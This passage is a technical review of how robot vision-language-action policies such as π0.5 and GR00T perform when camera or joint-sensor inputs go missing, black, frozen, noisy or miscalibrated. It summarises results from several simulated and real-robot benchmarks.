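# How Robot Policies Behave When a Camera, Depth or Joint-Sensor Stream Fails

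## What a robot policy senses and how each input can fail

A visuomotor policy is a learned function that turns camera images and other sensor readings into a robot's motor commands. The dominant kind is now the vision-language-action model (VLA), which also takes an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the dishes in the sink". Engineers usually build a VLA on a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web.

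A typical robot arm gives its policy images from two cameras. A scene camera, mounted away from the hand, views the arm and the workspace, while a wrist camera moves with the gripper and shows the handled object up close. Some robots add a depth sensor, which measures the distance to each visible surface. Most also report proprioception, the robot's readings of its own body: joint angles, the hand's pose (its position and orientation) and the gripper opening. These readings are also called the robot's state.

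Any one of these streams can fail while the others keep working. For example, a hand can cover a lens, a cable can drop frames, or a knock can turn a camera bracket by five degrees. The arm usually keeps moving, because a policy outputs actions for whatever numbers it receives. How badly the robot then performs depends on the fault and on how much the policy learned to rely on that stream during training. An ordinary test score does not measure that reliance directly.

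### One control cycle

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA built to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. At each decision, the part of the model that produces motion receives three images (one from a forward camera and one from a camera on each of the two wrists) and a state of 18 or 19 numbers covering the arm joints, grippers, torso lift and wheeled base. The model first generates a short written subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the motion for it.

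The network converts all its inputs into tokens, the vectors that a transformer processes. An image encoder cuts each picture into patches and outputs one vector per patch, while a lookup table converts the words of the instruction into vectors. Some inputs can contribute far more vectors than others. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduces OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA adapted from an earlier model, in which each camera view contributes 256 vectors and the robot's entire state contributes one. The transformer mixes all the vectors, and an output module produces an action chunk, a short sequence of actions predicted at once. In π0.5, this module starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth chunk over ten steps.

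A low-level controller then carries out the actions. On the π0.5 robots, it receives target poses 50 times a second and drives each joint toward its target with a simple feedback rule. These robots do no trajectory planning or collision checking, so no later stage catches a bad target.

In this loop, the controller reads the arm's position more often than the policy takes in new images. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how VLAs cope with altered hardware, gives the timings for a simulated arm running at 20 steps a second. The controller reads the arm's true position at every step, or every 50 milliseconds. OpenVLA-OFT takes in new images only after executing a full chunk of eight actions, which takes 400 milliseconds. In the same tests, π0.5 executed five actions before its next query, which took 250 milliseconds. Even when every sensor works, then, most actions are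 based on images that are already slightly old.

A policy can output delta actions, which command a movement from the current pose, such as two centimetres to the left, or absolute actions, which specify the pose to reach. The choice affects which sensor errors matter, because a policy that outputs absolute poses has to place the hand correctly in the robot's own coordinates, while a delta policy can often rely on the visible gap between the fingers and the object.

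Policies of this kind learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network so that the person's recorded actions become probable given what the sensors recorded. Black and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\right]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, o_t for the images and state at time t, ℓ for the instruction, and a_{t:t+H} for the chunk of actions that the demonstrator performed next. The average runs over all the recordings. Nothing in this formula specifies which input the network should use. Whatever predicts the demonstrator's next movement lowers the error, whether it is the sight of the cup or the fact that the elbow has reached a certain angle.

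There are two ways to test a policy. Open-loop evaluation compares its predicted actions with the recorded ones, starting each prediction from a clean recorded observation. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives the robot, so a small error in one action changes the arm's position, the next image and the next action. Sensor faults cause much of their harm through this feedback, so closed-loop results are stronger evidence than open-loop ones where both exist.

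### Which inputs arrive with meaning

Image and word tokens have learned meanings before robot training begins. GR00T N1, a VLA for humanoid robots that NVIDIA released openly (*GR00T N1*, 2025), has a vision-language component pretrained on internet-scale data, so it has already learned to connect a picture of a mug with the word "mug". *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that proprioception has no such pretraining. No web-sized collection of captioned joint angles exists, so the network has to learn what the numbers mean from robot demonstrations alone.

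The standard inputs of π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1 also include no depth map. *Contact-Aware Modality Augmentation for Fine-Tuning Robot Foundation Policies* (2025) describes how GR00T's design allows depth or contact sensing to be added during fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training on a particular robot. The policy then learns to use the added stream only from the fine-tuning demonstrations.

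Pretraining only partly prepares OpenVLA for extra camera views. The original model processed a single camera image. Kim and colleagues pass additional views through the same pretrained image encoder, so the content of a wrist picture is recognisable from the start. But the model learns what a wrist close-up implies for the next movement from only 500 demonstrations for each set of test tasks, compared with a million episodes in OpenVLA's original robot training.

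### How state enters the network

Designers have no standard way to feed proprioception into a policy, and the differences matter when researchers test one with corrupted state inputs.

π0.5 writes the state into the prompt. It rounds each number to one of a fixed set of values and inserts the result as text beside the instruction. In the version that Zhao and colleagues tested, with 256 possible values per number, this took about 66 tokens. The tokens come from the model's existing vocabulary, though a numeral's role in web text presumably says little about an elbow.

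OpenVLA-OFT uses a small separate network to convert the robot's state into one continuous vector, which it places in the same sequence as the image patches and words. GR00T N1 keeps the state out of the vision-language component. A small encoder, specific to each type of robot, passes the state straight to the module that generates actions, giving joint readings a short path to motor commands. That module processes the state alongside the partly generated action chunk and receives visual information from the vision-language component.

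Some VLAs take no state as input. Cui and colleagues report that the inference code of two of them, NORA and MolmoAct, never passes it to the network. (NORA also uses only the scene camera, not the wrist camera.) Both models scored exactly the same with a badly corrupted state as with a correct one. Cui and colleagues rightly don't call this robustness, because the corrupted state never reached the network.

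The same caution applies to π0.5, a more widely used model, because researchers disagree about whether the version released for the LIBERO tests, described below, reads state. Cui and colleagues list it as a model that does. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, a study of camera faults, write that it does not, and cite its published configuration file. They trained their own versions with and without state to compare the two. Cui and colleagues also found that corrupting the reported pose changed the released model's first action by no more than its ordinary random variation, which fits the claim that it does not use state. Until someone resolves the conflict, that model's lack of response to a wrong state is weak evidence about VLAs that do receive one.

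In the controlled comparison by Zhao and colleagues, adding the state when all inputs worked gave a small average gain of one to three percentage points, depending on how the state was fed into the policy.

### Kinds of fault

Researchers study six types of fault, which differ in what the policy receives and in whether the fault could be detected from a single reading.

| Fault | What the policy receives | Detectable from one reading? |
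|---|---|---|
| Missing stream | Nothing, with a marker that the input is unavailable | Yes, through the marker |
| Blackout | An all-black image, delivered as a normal frame | Usually, though the cause stays unknown |
| Freeze | The last frame or reading from before the fault | No |
| Intermittent loss | Good readings with gaps, black or frozen | Only where a gap is black or marked |
| Noise | The current reading plus random error | Often in images, rarely in joint readings |
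| Miscalibration | The current reading with a steady offset | Rarely |

A policy may not handle an input failure correctly even when the failure is easy to detect. A marker for a missing camera helps only if the network learned during training how to respond to it. Similarly, a black frame is easy to distinguish from an image of a kitchen, but a policy trained without black frames still converts them into tokens and acts on those tokens. Suh and colleagues list ordinary causes of black frames: a worker's hand or a nearby object in front of the lens, or a lighting failure.

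A freeze is harder to detect. A sensor or communication failure can stop new frames while the software keeps delivering the old one. Suppose the wrist image freezes just before a gripper's fingers touch a cup. The policy keeps receiving a sharp, well-lit picture of open fingers around the cup, even after the fingers close and perhaps tip it. If the policy's output depends mostly on the image, the arm may continue an approach that is already over and push the cup along the table. If it depends mostly on the state, the narrowing gripper reading may trigger the lift whether or not the cup is in the hand.

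A frozen camera image can't be recognized by inspecting it alone, because it is a real image that is out of date. Detecting the fault requires either an earlier frame for comparison or conflicting data from a second sensor, such as joint readings that show the arm moving while the wrist view stays still. Many current policies have little to compare the image with. π0.5 receives only the current images, and according to Zhao and colleagues, the vast majority of VLAs take only the current state. The fault is even harder to detect when the robot is motionless, because a working camera then also produces nearly identical images.

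The effect of intermittent loss depends largely on when it happens. At 20 steps a second, OpenVLA-OFT uses one set of images every 400 milliseconds to predict the next eight actions. A camera that drops out for 300 milliseconds between two queries therefore has no effect, but a single black frame at the moment of a query affects all eight actions.

Noise is easier to detect in some streams than in others. Heavy grain is obvious in a photograph, but a hand position that is off by two centimetres is still a possible hand position, so only jitter over several readings or a mismatch with the camera would show the error. Miscalibration is harder to detect because it doesn't cause jitter. A knocked scene camera changes the picture, but one picture cannot always show whether the camera or the table moved. Some miscalibrations leave no trace in the image. When Cui and colleagues simulate a wrong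 alignment between camera and arm by rotating every commanded movement by 2 to 25 degrees, the first image is identical to that of a healthy robot, and the fault shows only once the arm moves in a slightly wrong direction.

The robot's reported state is the numbers the policy receives. The low-level controller has its own estimate of where the arm is, which may be right even when the report is wrong. Cui and colleagues tested errors in each on OpenVLA-OFT, using one group of LIBERO tasks. With random position errors of two centimetres in the report alone, the policy succeeded in 96% of episodes. With the same errors in the controller's estimate, it succeeded in 47%, because the arm itself moved to the wrong places. The test covers one model and 100 episodes per noise level, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A faulty joint encoder on a real robot would corrupt both the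 report and the controller's estimate, so experiments that alter only the report understate the effect of such a fault.

### The test suites and what a success rate leaves out

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with a single Franka Panda arm. Its four commonly used suites vary the object layout, the objects, the goal and the task length. Each suite has ten tasks and 500 demonstrations, which use delta actions. The best open models succeed in 93 to 98% of ordinary episodes, so a drop caused by a fault is easy to see. But nothing in LIBERO moves unless the robot moves it, so a frozen scene image is less outdated than it would be in a room with people.

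The simulated benchmark in *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) is larger and harder, with 365 kitchen tasks for an arm on a mobile base and 2,500 kitchens for training. Sixty-five of the tasks are single skills, such as opening a drawer, and the other 300 are sequences of skills. Of four policies trained on many tasks at once, the strongest completed 43% of the single-skill tests and under 10% of the sequences. Scores that low leave little room to measure the drop a sensor fault causes, at least on the longer tasks.

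Both suites count an episode as a success if the goal condition holds before time runs out. This score doesn't distinguish a robot that stops moving from one that drives its hand into the table, or a careful success from one in which the robot knocks over a glass. Suh and colleagues therefore also record contact with other objects, dropped objects, sustained high forces, and joints that move too fast or come close to their limits. When they ran π0.5 on a real WidowX arm with the scene camera black from the start, it put a block into a bowl in nine of ten trials. In two of those nine, the arm also touched something other than the block, which didn't happen in any of the ten trials with working cameras.

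## Losing a camera partway through a task

In those WidowX trials, the scene camera was black from the first step. A camera can also fail partway through a task, after the policy has seen the scene and the arm has started moving. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this case, MAIL-Bench, in *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*. It uses 18 single-skill kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365 that the policies had trained on, with 50 fixed starting scenes for each, or 900 in all. Five of the tasks involve carrying an object from one place to another. Six involve small appliances such as a kettle or a stand mixer, and seven involve fixtures (drawers, doors, a tap, a stove knob) or driving the robot's base across the kitchen.

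### One reference run and nine replays

Jiang and colleagues start each scene with a reference run with every camera working. If the policy fails, they leave that scene out of their fault tests. If it succeeds, they record how many control steps it took and replay the scene nine times from the same saved simulator state and with the same random seed. They remove the wrist camera in three replays, all the scene cameras on the robot's base at once in another three, and all vision in the last three, which leaves the policy with only proprioception and the instruction.

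Within each set of three, the policy loses its camera at 30, 45 or 60% of its own completion time and never gets it back. A policy that takes 300 steps, or 15 seconds, would lose its camera at step 90, 135 or 180. If every policy lost its camera at the same step, a slow one might still be reaching for the object when a fast one had already put it down.

A flag marks the lost camera as unavailable, so this is a missing stream rather than a blackout. When the camera is lost, the benchmark software also discards the unexecuted part of the current action chunk and queries the policy again. Otherwise, a policy with long chunks could continue for a while with actions it planned before the loss.

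The score for task *j* combines ordinary competence with what survives each fault:

$$h_j=\frac{n_j}{50},\qquad r_{j,c}=\frac{n_{j,c}}{n_j},\qquad S_j=\frac{h_j+r_{j,1}+r_{j,2}+\dots+r_{j,9}}{10},\qquad S=\frac{S_1+S_2+\dots+S_{18}}{18}$$

Here n_j is the number of scenes the policy solves with all cameras working, and n_{j,c} is the number of those scenes it still solves under fault *c*. So h_j is healthy success and r_{j,c} is retained success. S_j gives equal weight to healthy success and to each of the nine faults, and the final score S is the mean of S_j over the 18 tasks. A task that the policy never solves scores zero.

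GR00T N1.5, a later version of GR00T N1, had a success rate of 0.732 on the five pick-and-place tasks with all sensors working. When the wrist camera was lost at the three onset times, it retained 0.163, 0.276 and 0.341 of that rate. The fractions were 0.165, 0.224 and 0.424 when the scene cameras were lost, and 0.000, 0.000 and 0.010 when all vision was lost. Its score of 0.234 is the mean of these ten numbers.

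### What the two base policies retained

Jiang and colleagues tested GR00T N1.5 and π0.5, both trained on RoboCasa365 demonstrations. Each cell of the table gives three fractions, for camera losses at 30, 45 and 60% of completion time.

| Policy and tasks | Score | Healthy | Scene cameras lost | Wrist camera lost | All vision lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, pick-and-place | 0.234 | 0.732 | 0.165 / 0.224 / 0.424 | 0.163 / 0.276 / 0.341 | 0.000 / 0.000 / 0.010 |
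| π0.5, pick-and-place | 0.196 | 0.636 | 0.239 / 0.245 / 0.375 | 0.059 / 0.098 / 0.200 | 0.000 / 0.014 / 0.089 |
| GR00T N1.5, small appliances | 0.257 | 0.290 | 0.245 / 0.296 / 0.403 | 0.153 / 0.277 / 0.398 | 0.110 / 0.170 / 0.226 |
| π0.5, small appliances | 0.250 | 0.257 | 0.291 / 0.343 / 0.413 | 0.270 / 0.264 / 0.342 | 0.065 / 0.095 / 0.156 |
| GR00T N1.5, fixtures and navigation | 0.246 | 0.386 | 0.308 / 0.319 / 0.398 | 0.178 / 0.253 / 0.385 | 0.029 / 0.084 / 0.119 |
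| π0.5, fixtures and navigation | 0.308 | 0.360 | 0.453 / 0.469 / 0.602 | 0.151 / 0.266 / 0.355 | 0.043 / 0.129 / 0.254 |

In pick-and-place tasks, π0.5 retained 5.9% of its successes when it lost the wrist camera early, compared with 23.9% when it lost the scene cameras early. GR00T N1.5 did about equally badly in both cases.

The per-task results add up to 362 of 900 scenes solved by π0.5 with all cameras working. Of those 362, it still solved 142 when the scene cameras failed early in the task, 73 when the wrist camera did, and 15 when all cameras did. GR00T N1.5 solved 405 scenes with all cameras working, and still solved 102, 84 and 23 of them after the same three failures. For both policies, losing the wrist camera did more harm overall than losing the two scene cameras, though the difference was small for GR00T N1.5.

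Later losses usually hurt less, presumably because less of the task remains. Averaged over all 18 tasks, GR00T N1.5 retained 0.165 after losing the wrist camera at 30% and 0.377 at 60%, which is still poor with more than half the task done. Losing the camera later made no difference on one task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter. Of the 21 scenes GR00T N1.5 had solved on that task, it still solved none after a wrist loss at 30%, one at 45% and none at 60%.

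The onset times don't show whether the gripper already held the object when the camera failed, since 60% of completion time can fall before the grasp in one scene and after it in another. The results therefore can't distinguish a policy that needs the wrist view only to grasp from one that also needs it to carry and place the object.

### Why the wrist view often matters most

A wrist camera gives a close view of the gap that the policy has to close between the fingers and the object. In a scene camera's image, the same gap covers only a few pixels, and the hand may hide it. The per-task results mostly fit this explanation, including those for the sink tap and drawers, where the fingers have to meet a small handle. With all cameras working, π0.5 turned on the tap in 30 scenes. It still succeeded in all 30 after losing the scene cameras early, but in none after losing the wrist camera early.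 For drawers, it succeeded in 28 scenes with all cameras, in 17 of those without the scene cameras, and in none without the wrist camera.

When the task was closing a fridge, by contrast, losing the scene cameras hurt both policies more than losing the wrist camera. π0.5 kept 16 of 23 successes without the wrist camera and 2 of 23 without the scene cameras, while GR00T N1.5 kept 20 of 35 and 6 of 35. Pushing a large door needs little precision, but the robot has to locate the door, and a camera on the hand may not show it. The scene cameras also mattered more to GR00T N1.5 when it moved objects from the counter into a cabinet. It kept 19 of 41 successes without the wrist camera and 7 of 41 without the scene cameras, perhaps because the cabinet is outside the wrist camera's view for much of the task.

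Some pushing and sliding tasks can still succeed without vision. When every camera failed at 60% of completion time, π0.5 still closed the fridge in 13 of 23 scenes and slid the dishwasher rack in 18 of 32. An arm that has already made contact can finish such a task by continuing in the same direction. Pick-and-place can't be finished this way, and under the same fault GR00T N1.5 completed 2 of the 183 scenes it had solved with working cameras.

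With the same cameras, GR00T N1.5 can still complete the task after far more of these camera losses if it has been fine-tuned with some views missing. So some of the original failures happened because the policy had never trained without the lost view, even though the remaining inputs were enough to do the task. This fine-tuning is half of a remedy called MINT that Jiang and colleagues propose.

### What the score rewards

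The retained fractions are most reliable for comparing faults within one policy, because all nine replays use the same scenes. They are less reliable for comparing policies, because each policy is replayed only in the scenes it solved, so a policy that succeeds only in the easiest scenes gets an easier robustness test.

A policy can score well despite solving few scenes. In the task of closing a toaster oven door, π0.5 solved 2 of the 50 scenes and GR00T N1.5 solved 12. But π0.5 happened to succeed in its two scenes under many of the faults too, so it scored 0.554 on the task, against 0.266 for GR00T N1.5. The 0.554 ties π0.5's best score on any of the 18 tasks.

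There is also a bias in the other direction. π0.5 never solved three of the tasks, and the benchmark counts these as zeros in its average retained success, although retained success is undefined there. GR00T N1.5 solved every task at least once. The overall scores are 0.257 for π0.5 (95% interval 0.221 to 0.275) and 0.246 for GR00T N1.5 (0.227 to 0.265). The intervals overlap, and the scores give no good reason to call either policy more robust.

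The score also credits a policy for surviving the loss of a camera it never used. Jiang and colleagues intend this, arguing that being unaffected by a removal is evidence of robustness. That is reasonable for someone deploying a robot, because losing a camera the policy ignores can't make it fail. But suppose a policy ignores its wrist camera, solves 40% of the scenes in every task and fails whenever the scene cameras disappear. Its score would be (0.4 + 3)/10, or 0.34, which is higher than either real policy's score. Healthy success makes up a tenth of the score, so raising that success rate from 40% to 90% would add only 0.05. To learn how a policy uses its cameras, a reader needs to look at the nine fractions separately.

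The fractions probably overstate the effect of losing a camera somewhat. The replays include only scenes where the policy succeeded once, and some of those successes were probably lucky. The fault also forces a fresh query at a moment when the reference run had none. A control replay with the same forced query and every camera working would show how many successes disappear for these reasons alone. The same error affects the wrist and scene conditions alike, so it can't explain why π0.5 succeeded about twice as often after one loss as after the other.

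### Black images from the first step

While studying why some models tolerate changes in lighting, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran a simpler test on LIBERO that replaced camera images with black frames for the whole episode. Success fell to nearly zero when every image was black, but three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3% of episodes when only the scene image was black.

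These LIBERO-Plus figures look better than the MAIL-Bench results, even though the scene view was missing from the start, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly. LIBERO-Plus gives the policy a black image, while MAIL-Bench marks the image as missing. LIBERO-Plus also counts all episodes, rather than only those the policy had already solved, and objects in LIBERO stay close to their usual places.

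Fei and colleagues found that adding distracting objects to the table had little effect on several models' success, but moving the target reduced it sharply. They conclude that the models had largely memorised where objects are. If so, a policy could bring the hand near the usual spot without a scene view, then use the wrist camera to finish the task. That would account for the 43 to 67%, though nobody has tested this by moving the target and blacking out the scene camera together.

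Fei and colleagues don't report the reverse test, with only the wrist image black, but they do compare OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained without a wrist camera. On ordinary LIBERO episodes, the version with a wrist camera succeeded 97.1% of the time and the version without one 95.3%. The gap was larger when the scene camera was moved to new viewpoints (59.7% with a wrist camera, 16.8% without) and when the lighting was altered (85.8% and 68.2%).

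On ordinary LIBERO episodes, a policy trained without a wrist camera scores less than two points below one that has it. A large drop on MAIL-Bench when a camera disappears therefore doesn't prove that the task requires that view. The policy may have learned to depend on a view it could have done without. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison spans two benchmarks and two kinds of policy. Settling the question would require training a RoboCasa365 policy without the wrist camera and testing it on the same 900 scenes.

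A real-robot test in the supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* supports the idea that the wrist and scene cameras serve different purposes. In a cookie-picking task with altered camera views, the robot relied mainly on the wrist view for grasping, while the scene view determined how accurately it placed the cookie. This is an observation from a small test, not an experiment in which a camera was removed. Success rates at each difficulty level move in steps of 20 points, which suggests about five trials per condition.

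### Changing the number of cameras before the task

A robot may also start work with a different set of cameras than it trained with. Most VLAs expect a fixed number of images in a fixed order, so even adding a camera can require retraining. *VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a second visual pathway to π0.5 to get around this. An encoder takes any number of images, each with its camera's position, orientation and lens parameters, and compresses them into a fixed number of tokens. The policy receives these tokens alongside its usual images. During training, the encoder receives images from a random subset of the cameras, and a decoder reconstructs the views from all of them.

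On 16 simulated two-armed tasks, Han and colleagues compared one such model, VersaCamVLA, with ordinary π0.5 policies trained separately for three and four views. The ordinary policies succeeded in 35.9% of trials with three views and 48.9% with four. VersaCamVLA reached 52.6% with three, 53.4% with four, 53.1% with five and 55.6% with six. With 100 trials per task, the differences among its four results are close to sampling noise, so its performance hardly changed with the number of cameras. On three tasks with a real two-armed robot, the ordinary policies scored 31.7% with three views and 41.7% with four. VersaCamVLA scored 53.3% with four and 65.0% when the experimenters added a fifth at test time.

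These results show that a suitable input format can make a policy much less sensitive to the number of cameras. They are weaker evidence about failures, because Han and colleagues set the cameras before each trial, kept them working throughout, and never used fewer than three. π0.5's usual images also still enter through their original fixed slots. If one of those cameras failed mid-task, its slot would lose its input, and the extra tokens might or might not make up for it.

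### A general model that moves its remaining camera

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) studies AMP1, a system in which a general-purpose AI model controls a robot arm by writing Python code. The code requests camera images, measures objects and sends the arm along a short path. The model then examines the result and writes more code. AMP1 has no network trained on robot demonstrations to turn images into actions.

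RoboLab-120 is a simulated suite of 120 tabletop tasks with fixed scene cameras and a wrist camera. AMP1, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 82.8% of episodes with every camera, 80.8% without the wrist camera, and 80.0% with only the wrist camera. The 95% interval for the first figure is 80.6 to 84.9%, so the loss is small and hard to tell from chance.

With only a wrist camera, the system moves the arm to get a better view. In one episode it had to put seven cubes and blocks into a bin, some of which were out of sight at the start. It raised the gripper to 0.62 metres above the table for an overview, then shifted the camera 20 centimetres toward the robot, which brought another block into view. Before each grasp it hovered low over the object to measure it again, because the overview had made some cubes look about two centimetres tall instead of five.

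A VLA trained by imitation is unlikely to learn to lift its arm to look around when it loses the scene camera, even though the arm can physically make that movement. The people who recorded its demonstrations could see the whole table and seldom needed to look around this way, so the training data contains few examples of a useful response.

In the one-camera runs, the simulator still supplied noise-free depth and exact camera calibration, and AMP1 kept software tools that build a 3D model of the scene. Bagherieh and colleagues removed these aids in separate tests with all the cameras working. Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 82.8% to 81.9% without the tools, to 81.1% when depth was also removed, and to 75.8% when calibration was removed as well. Over the same steps, the average number of calls to the model per episode rose from 34.8 to 38.7, 46.3 and 53.5, because it had to work out positions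 by comparing images from different views.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, fell from 51.6% to 10.7% when it had only ordinary colour images, which shows that a weaker model can't rebuild missing geometry. Bagherieh and colleagues ran the camera-removal test only on Opus 5.5, so their results don't show how a weaker model would manage with one camera.

AMP1 also began each of these episodes with its reduced set of cameras, so the 80% figures don't measure the effect of losing a camera mid-task. And the simulator paused during the model's reasoning. In trials on a real arm with all cameras working, successful episodes averaged 280 seconds, and the arm spent 211 of them waiting for reasoning and image processing. The model can't revise a movement while the arm is carrying it out, so if a camera failed during a movement, the arm would finish the planned path before the system could respond.

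## Black images and frozen images

AMP1 began each episode with all cameras working, and MAIL-Bench flags a lost camera as unavailable. Black and frozen images come without such a flag, and the policy processes them as if they were current. Suh and colleagues compared these two faults on the same policies and tasks.

### Four policies with one faulty camera

They fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later release of GR00T N1, once with the robot's state as an input and once without it. They tested the four resulting policies on three LIBERO suites, with ten tasks per suite and 15 starting positions per task, or 450 episodes per condition. In each test, one camera failed while the other image, the instruction and any state input stayed correct.

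The table gives the percentage of episodes that succeeded when the fault lasted from the first step to the last.

| Policy | Both cameras working | Scene black | Wrist black | Scene frozen | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with state | 93.1 | 28.9 | 13.1 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| π0.5 without state | 94.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GR00T with state | 98.7 | 51.6 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| GR00T without state | 97.1 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

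For every policy and either camera, a frozen image hurt performance at least as much as a black one. This is odd if a camera is only a source of information, because a frozen scene image still shows most objects exactly where they are, while a black image shows nothing.

Suh and colleagues trained each of the four policies only once, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Their other experiments suggest that some would vary a lot. Two π0.5 policies with state input, which differed in training details such as weight averaging, succeeded in 2.7% and 25.3% of episodes in one suite when the scene camera froze. Both failed every episode when the wrist camera froze. The result for a frozen wrist camera therefore looks reliable, but the exact figures for a frozen scene camera are less certain.

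*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) independently compares stale images with missing ones, using six models and 40 LIBERO tasks. The stale condition averages three fixed delays, a freeze and a replay of old footage. The missing condition includes dropping the view, filling its slot with a constant image, and copying in the picture from the other camera. When the scene camera was faulty, π0.5 succeeded in 21.4% of episodes with stale images and 43.3% with missing ones. Two other VLAs, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, also did worse with stale scene images. When the wrist camera was faulty, two of these three models did worse with missing images. π0.5 succeeded in 19.7% of episodes with a stale wrist view and 2.2% with a missing one. This doesn't contradict Suh and colleagues, because short delays probably do less harm than a permanent freeze and so would raise the average success rate in the stale condition. But the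 claim that old images are worse than none holds for a lasting freeze and not for every delay.

Most of the models in these tests depend most on the wrist camera, but LaWAM depends more on the scene camera. LaWAM, which predicts how the scene will develop as well as what to do, succeeded in 35.0% of episodes with only the scene camera and 0.9% with only the wrist camera.

A black image removes information and also gives the network a picture unlike anything in its training data, so a drop in success could come from either. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) makes this point about its own result, in which a small policy trained from scratch went from 80 successes in 200 episodes to none when its scene image turned black. The losses in the blackout columns above may also come partly from the unfamiliar input, particularly since Suh and colleagues recovered most of the scene-blackout loss by including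 black frames in training.

### How the commands go wrong

A black image differs from a normal one immediately, while a frozen image is correct at first and becomes wrong only as the arm moves away from the position it shows.

Suh and colleagues measured this by taking the cosine of the angle between each movement command and the command the same policy gave in a matching healthy episode. The cosine is 1 when the directions agree and 0 when they are at right angles. Over the first 20 steps of a freeze, or one second, the median cosine was at least 0.99 for all four policies and both cameras. Between steps 50 and 80, it fell to between 0.12 and 0.33 with a frozen scene camera and close to zero with a frozen wrist camera.

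Under blackout, some commands changed direction within the first 20 steps. The median cosine was 0.85 for π0.5 without state when the scene camera went black, and 0.50 for GR00T without state when the wrist camera did. In other cases the direction stayed nearly normal at first, but the cosine doesn't measure the size of a movement, and Suh and colleagues report that blackout also suppresses movement. With state input and a black wrist camera, both models kept moving in roughly the right direction, with a cosine of about 0.75 between steps 50 and 80. They still failed nearly nine times in ten, presumably because gripping a bowl with two fingers requires a more accurate approach.

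Some delay between image and action is normal. *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) reports that ordinary cameras and joint sensors can each lag by tens of milliseconds, and action chunks add more. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, a study of slow policies, define staleness as the average time between capturing an image and executing an action based on it. If the robot executes H actions per chunk and the model needs L steps to compute them, the first action relies on an image L steps old and the last on one that is L + H − 1 steps old. The average is the midpoint:

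$$\text{staleness}=\frac{H-1}{2}+L$$

π0.5 executed five actions per chunk in the fault tests and GR00T eight. Ignoring computing time, their healthy staleness was 2 and 3.5 steps, or 0.1 and 0.175 seconds. In a freeze, the age of the image grows by one step with every step the robot takes, so between steps 50 and 80 the picture is 2.5 to 4 seconds old.

The first second of a freeze is harmless here partly because nothing in LIBERO moves by itself. When Wen and colleagues made the target objects move at 10 centimetres a second, a 100-millisecond delay cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. With targets like these, a freeze would probably do harm well within the first second.

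*WasserMan* (2026) helps to identify what a frozen image lacks by comparing it with moving images from the wrong robot. In its simulations, an underwater robot opens a hatch or turns a valve using a wrist camera and live readings of its own state. The experimenters tested two kinds of imitation-trained policy, each trained three times. When the policies received only the first wrist image throughout each episode, they completed none of 360 episodes. The experimenters then swapped live images between pairs of simulations running at the same time. The policies again completed no valve episodes, but on the hatch task one kind completed 88.9% of episodes and the other completed all 90, about as many as with their own images.

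The swapped pictures came from a robot at a similar stage of the same task, and the hatch had been in the same place in all the training data. To open the hatch, the policies therefore seem to have needed the image mainly to track progress through the task, which a frozen image cannot show because it always shows the beginning. The same may be true in LIBERO, where a policy may keep reaching because the image still shows the hand above the table. Live joint readings show that the arm has moved, so they could in principle correct this, but they did not prevent the failures in either experiment.

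### Before and after the grasp

The MAIL-Bench results do not show whether a policy needs its wrist camera only to grasp an object or also to carry it. Suh and colleagues varied when each fault began for π0.5 with state, again with 150 episodes per condition. When the wrist image went black at the start, the policy succeeded in 35 episodes, compared with 115 when it went black around the grasp and 130 when it went black while the gripper held the object. So this policy needs the wrist view mostly to grasp objects.

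A frozen wrist camera followed the same pattern, with 0 successes when the fault began at the start, 103 when it began around the grasp and 112 when it began during the hold. The pattern was different for a frozen scene camera, with 9, 11 and still only 47 successes at the same stages. When the scene camera went black during the hold instead of freezing, the policy succeeded in 132 episodes.

This is probably because a freeze does damage in proportion to how much the true image would have changed, and the two views change at different rates once the gripper has closed. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the held object stays in the same part of the image all the way to the destination, and a frozen image of it stays nearly accurate. A frozen image from the scene camera goes out of date as soon as the arm begins to carry the object away.

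A further test fits this explanation. Suh and colleagues gave the policies a current image from one camera and an image from ten frames earlier from the other. They computed an action without executing it and checked whether it was closer to the action for two current images or for two old ones. π0.5 with state followed the wrist camera in 77.0% of cases early in an episode, but followed the scene camera in 61.5% during transport. GR00T with state followed the wrist camera in 88.5% of cases early on and in only 52.5% during transport. These figures cover only the half of the observations in which the old and current images led to the most different actions.

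They also showed the target object three centimetres out of place in one view and correctly in the other. Let **u**₀ be the movement commanded when both views show the original position, **u**₁ the movement when both show the shifted one, and **u**_c the movement when only camera *c* shows the shift. The influence of camera *c* is then

$$P_c=\frac{(\mathbf{u}_c-\mathbf{u}_0)\cdot(\mathbf{u}_1-\mathbf{u}_0)}{\lVert\mathbf{u}_1-\mathbf{u}_0\rVert^2}$$

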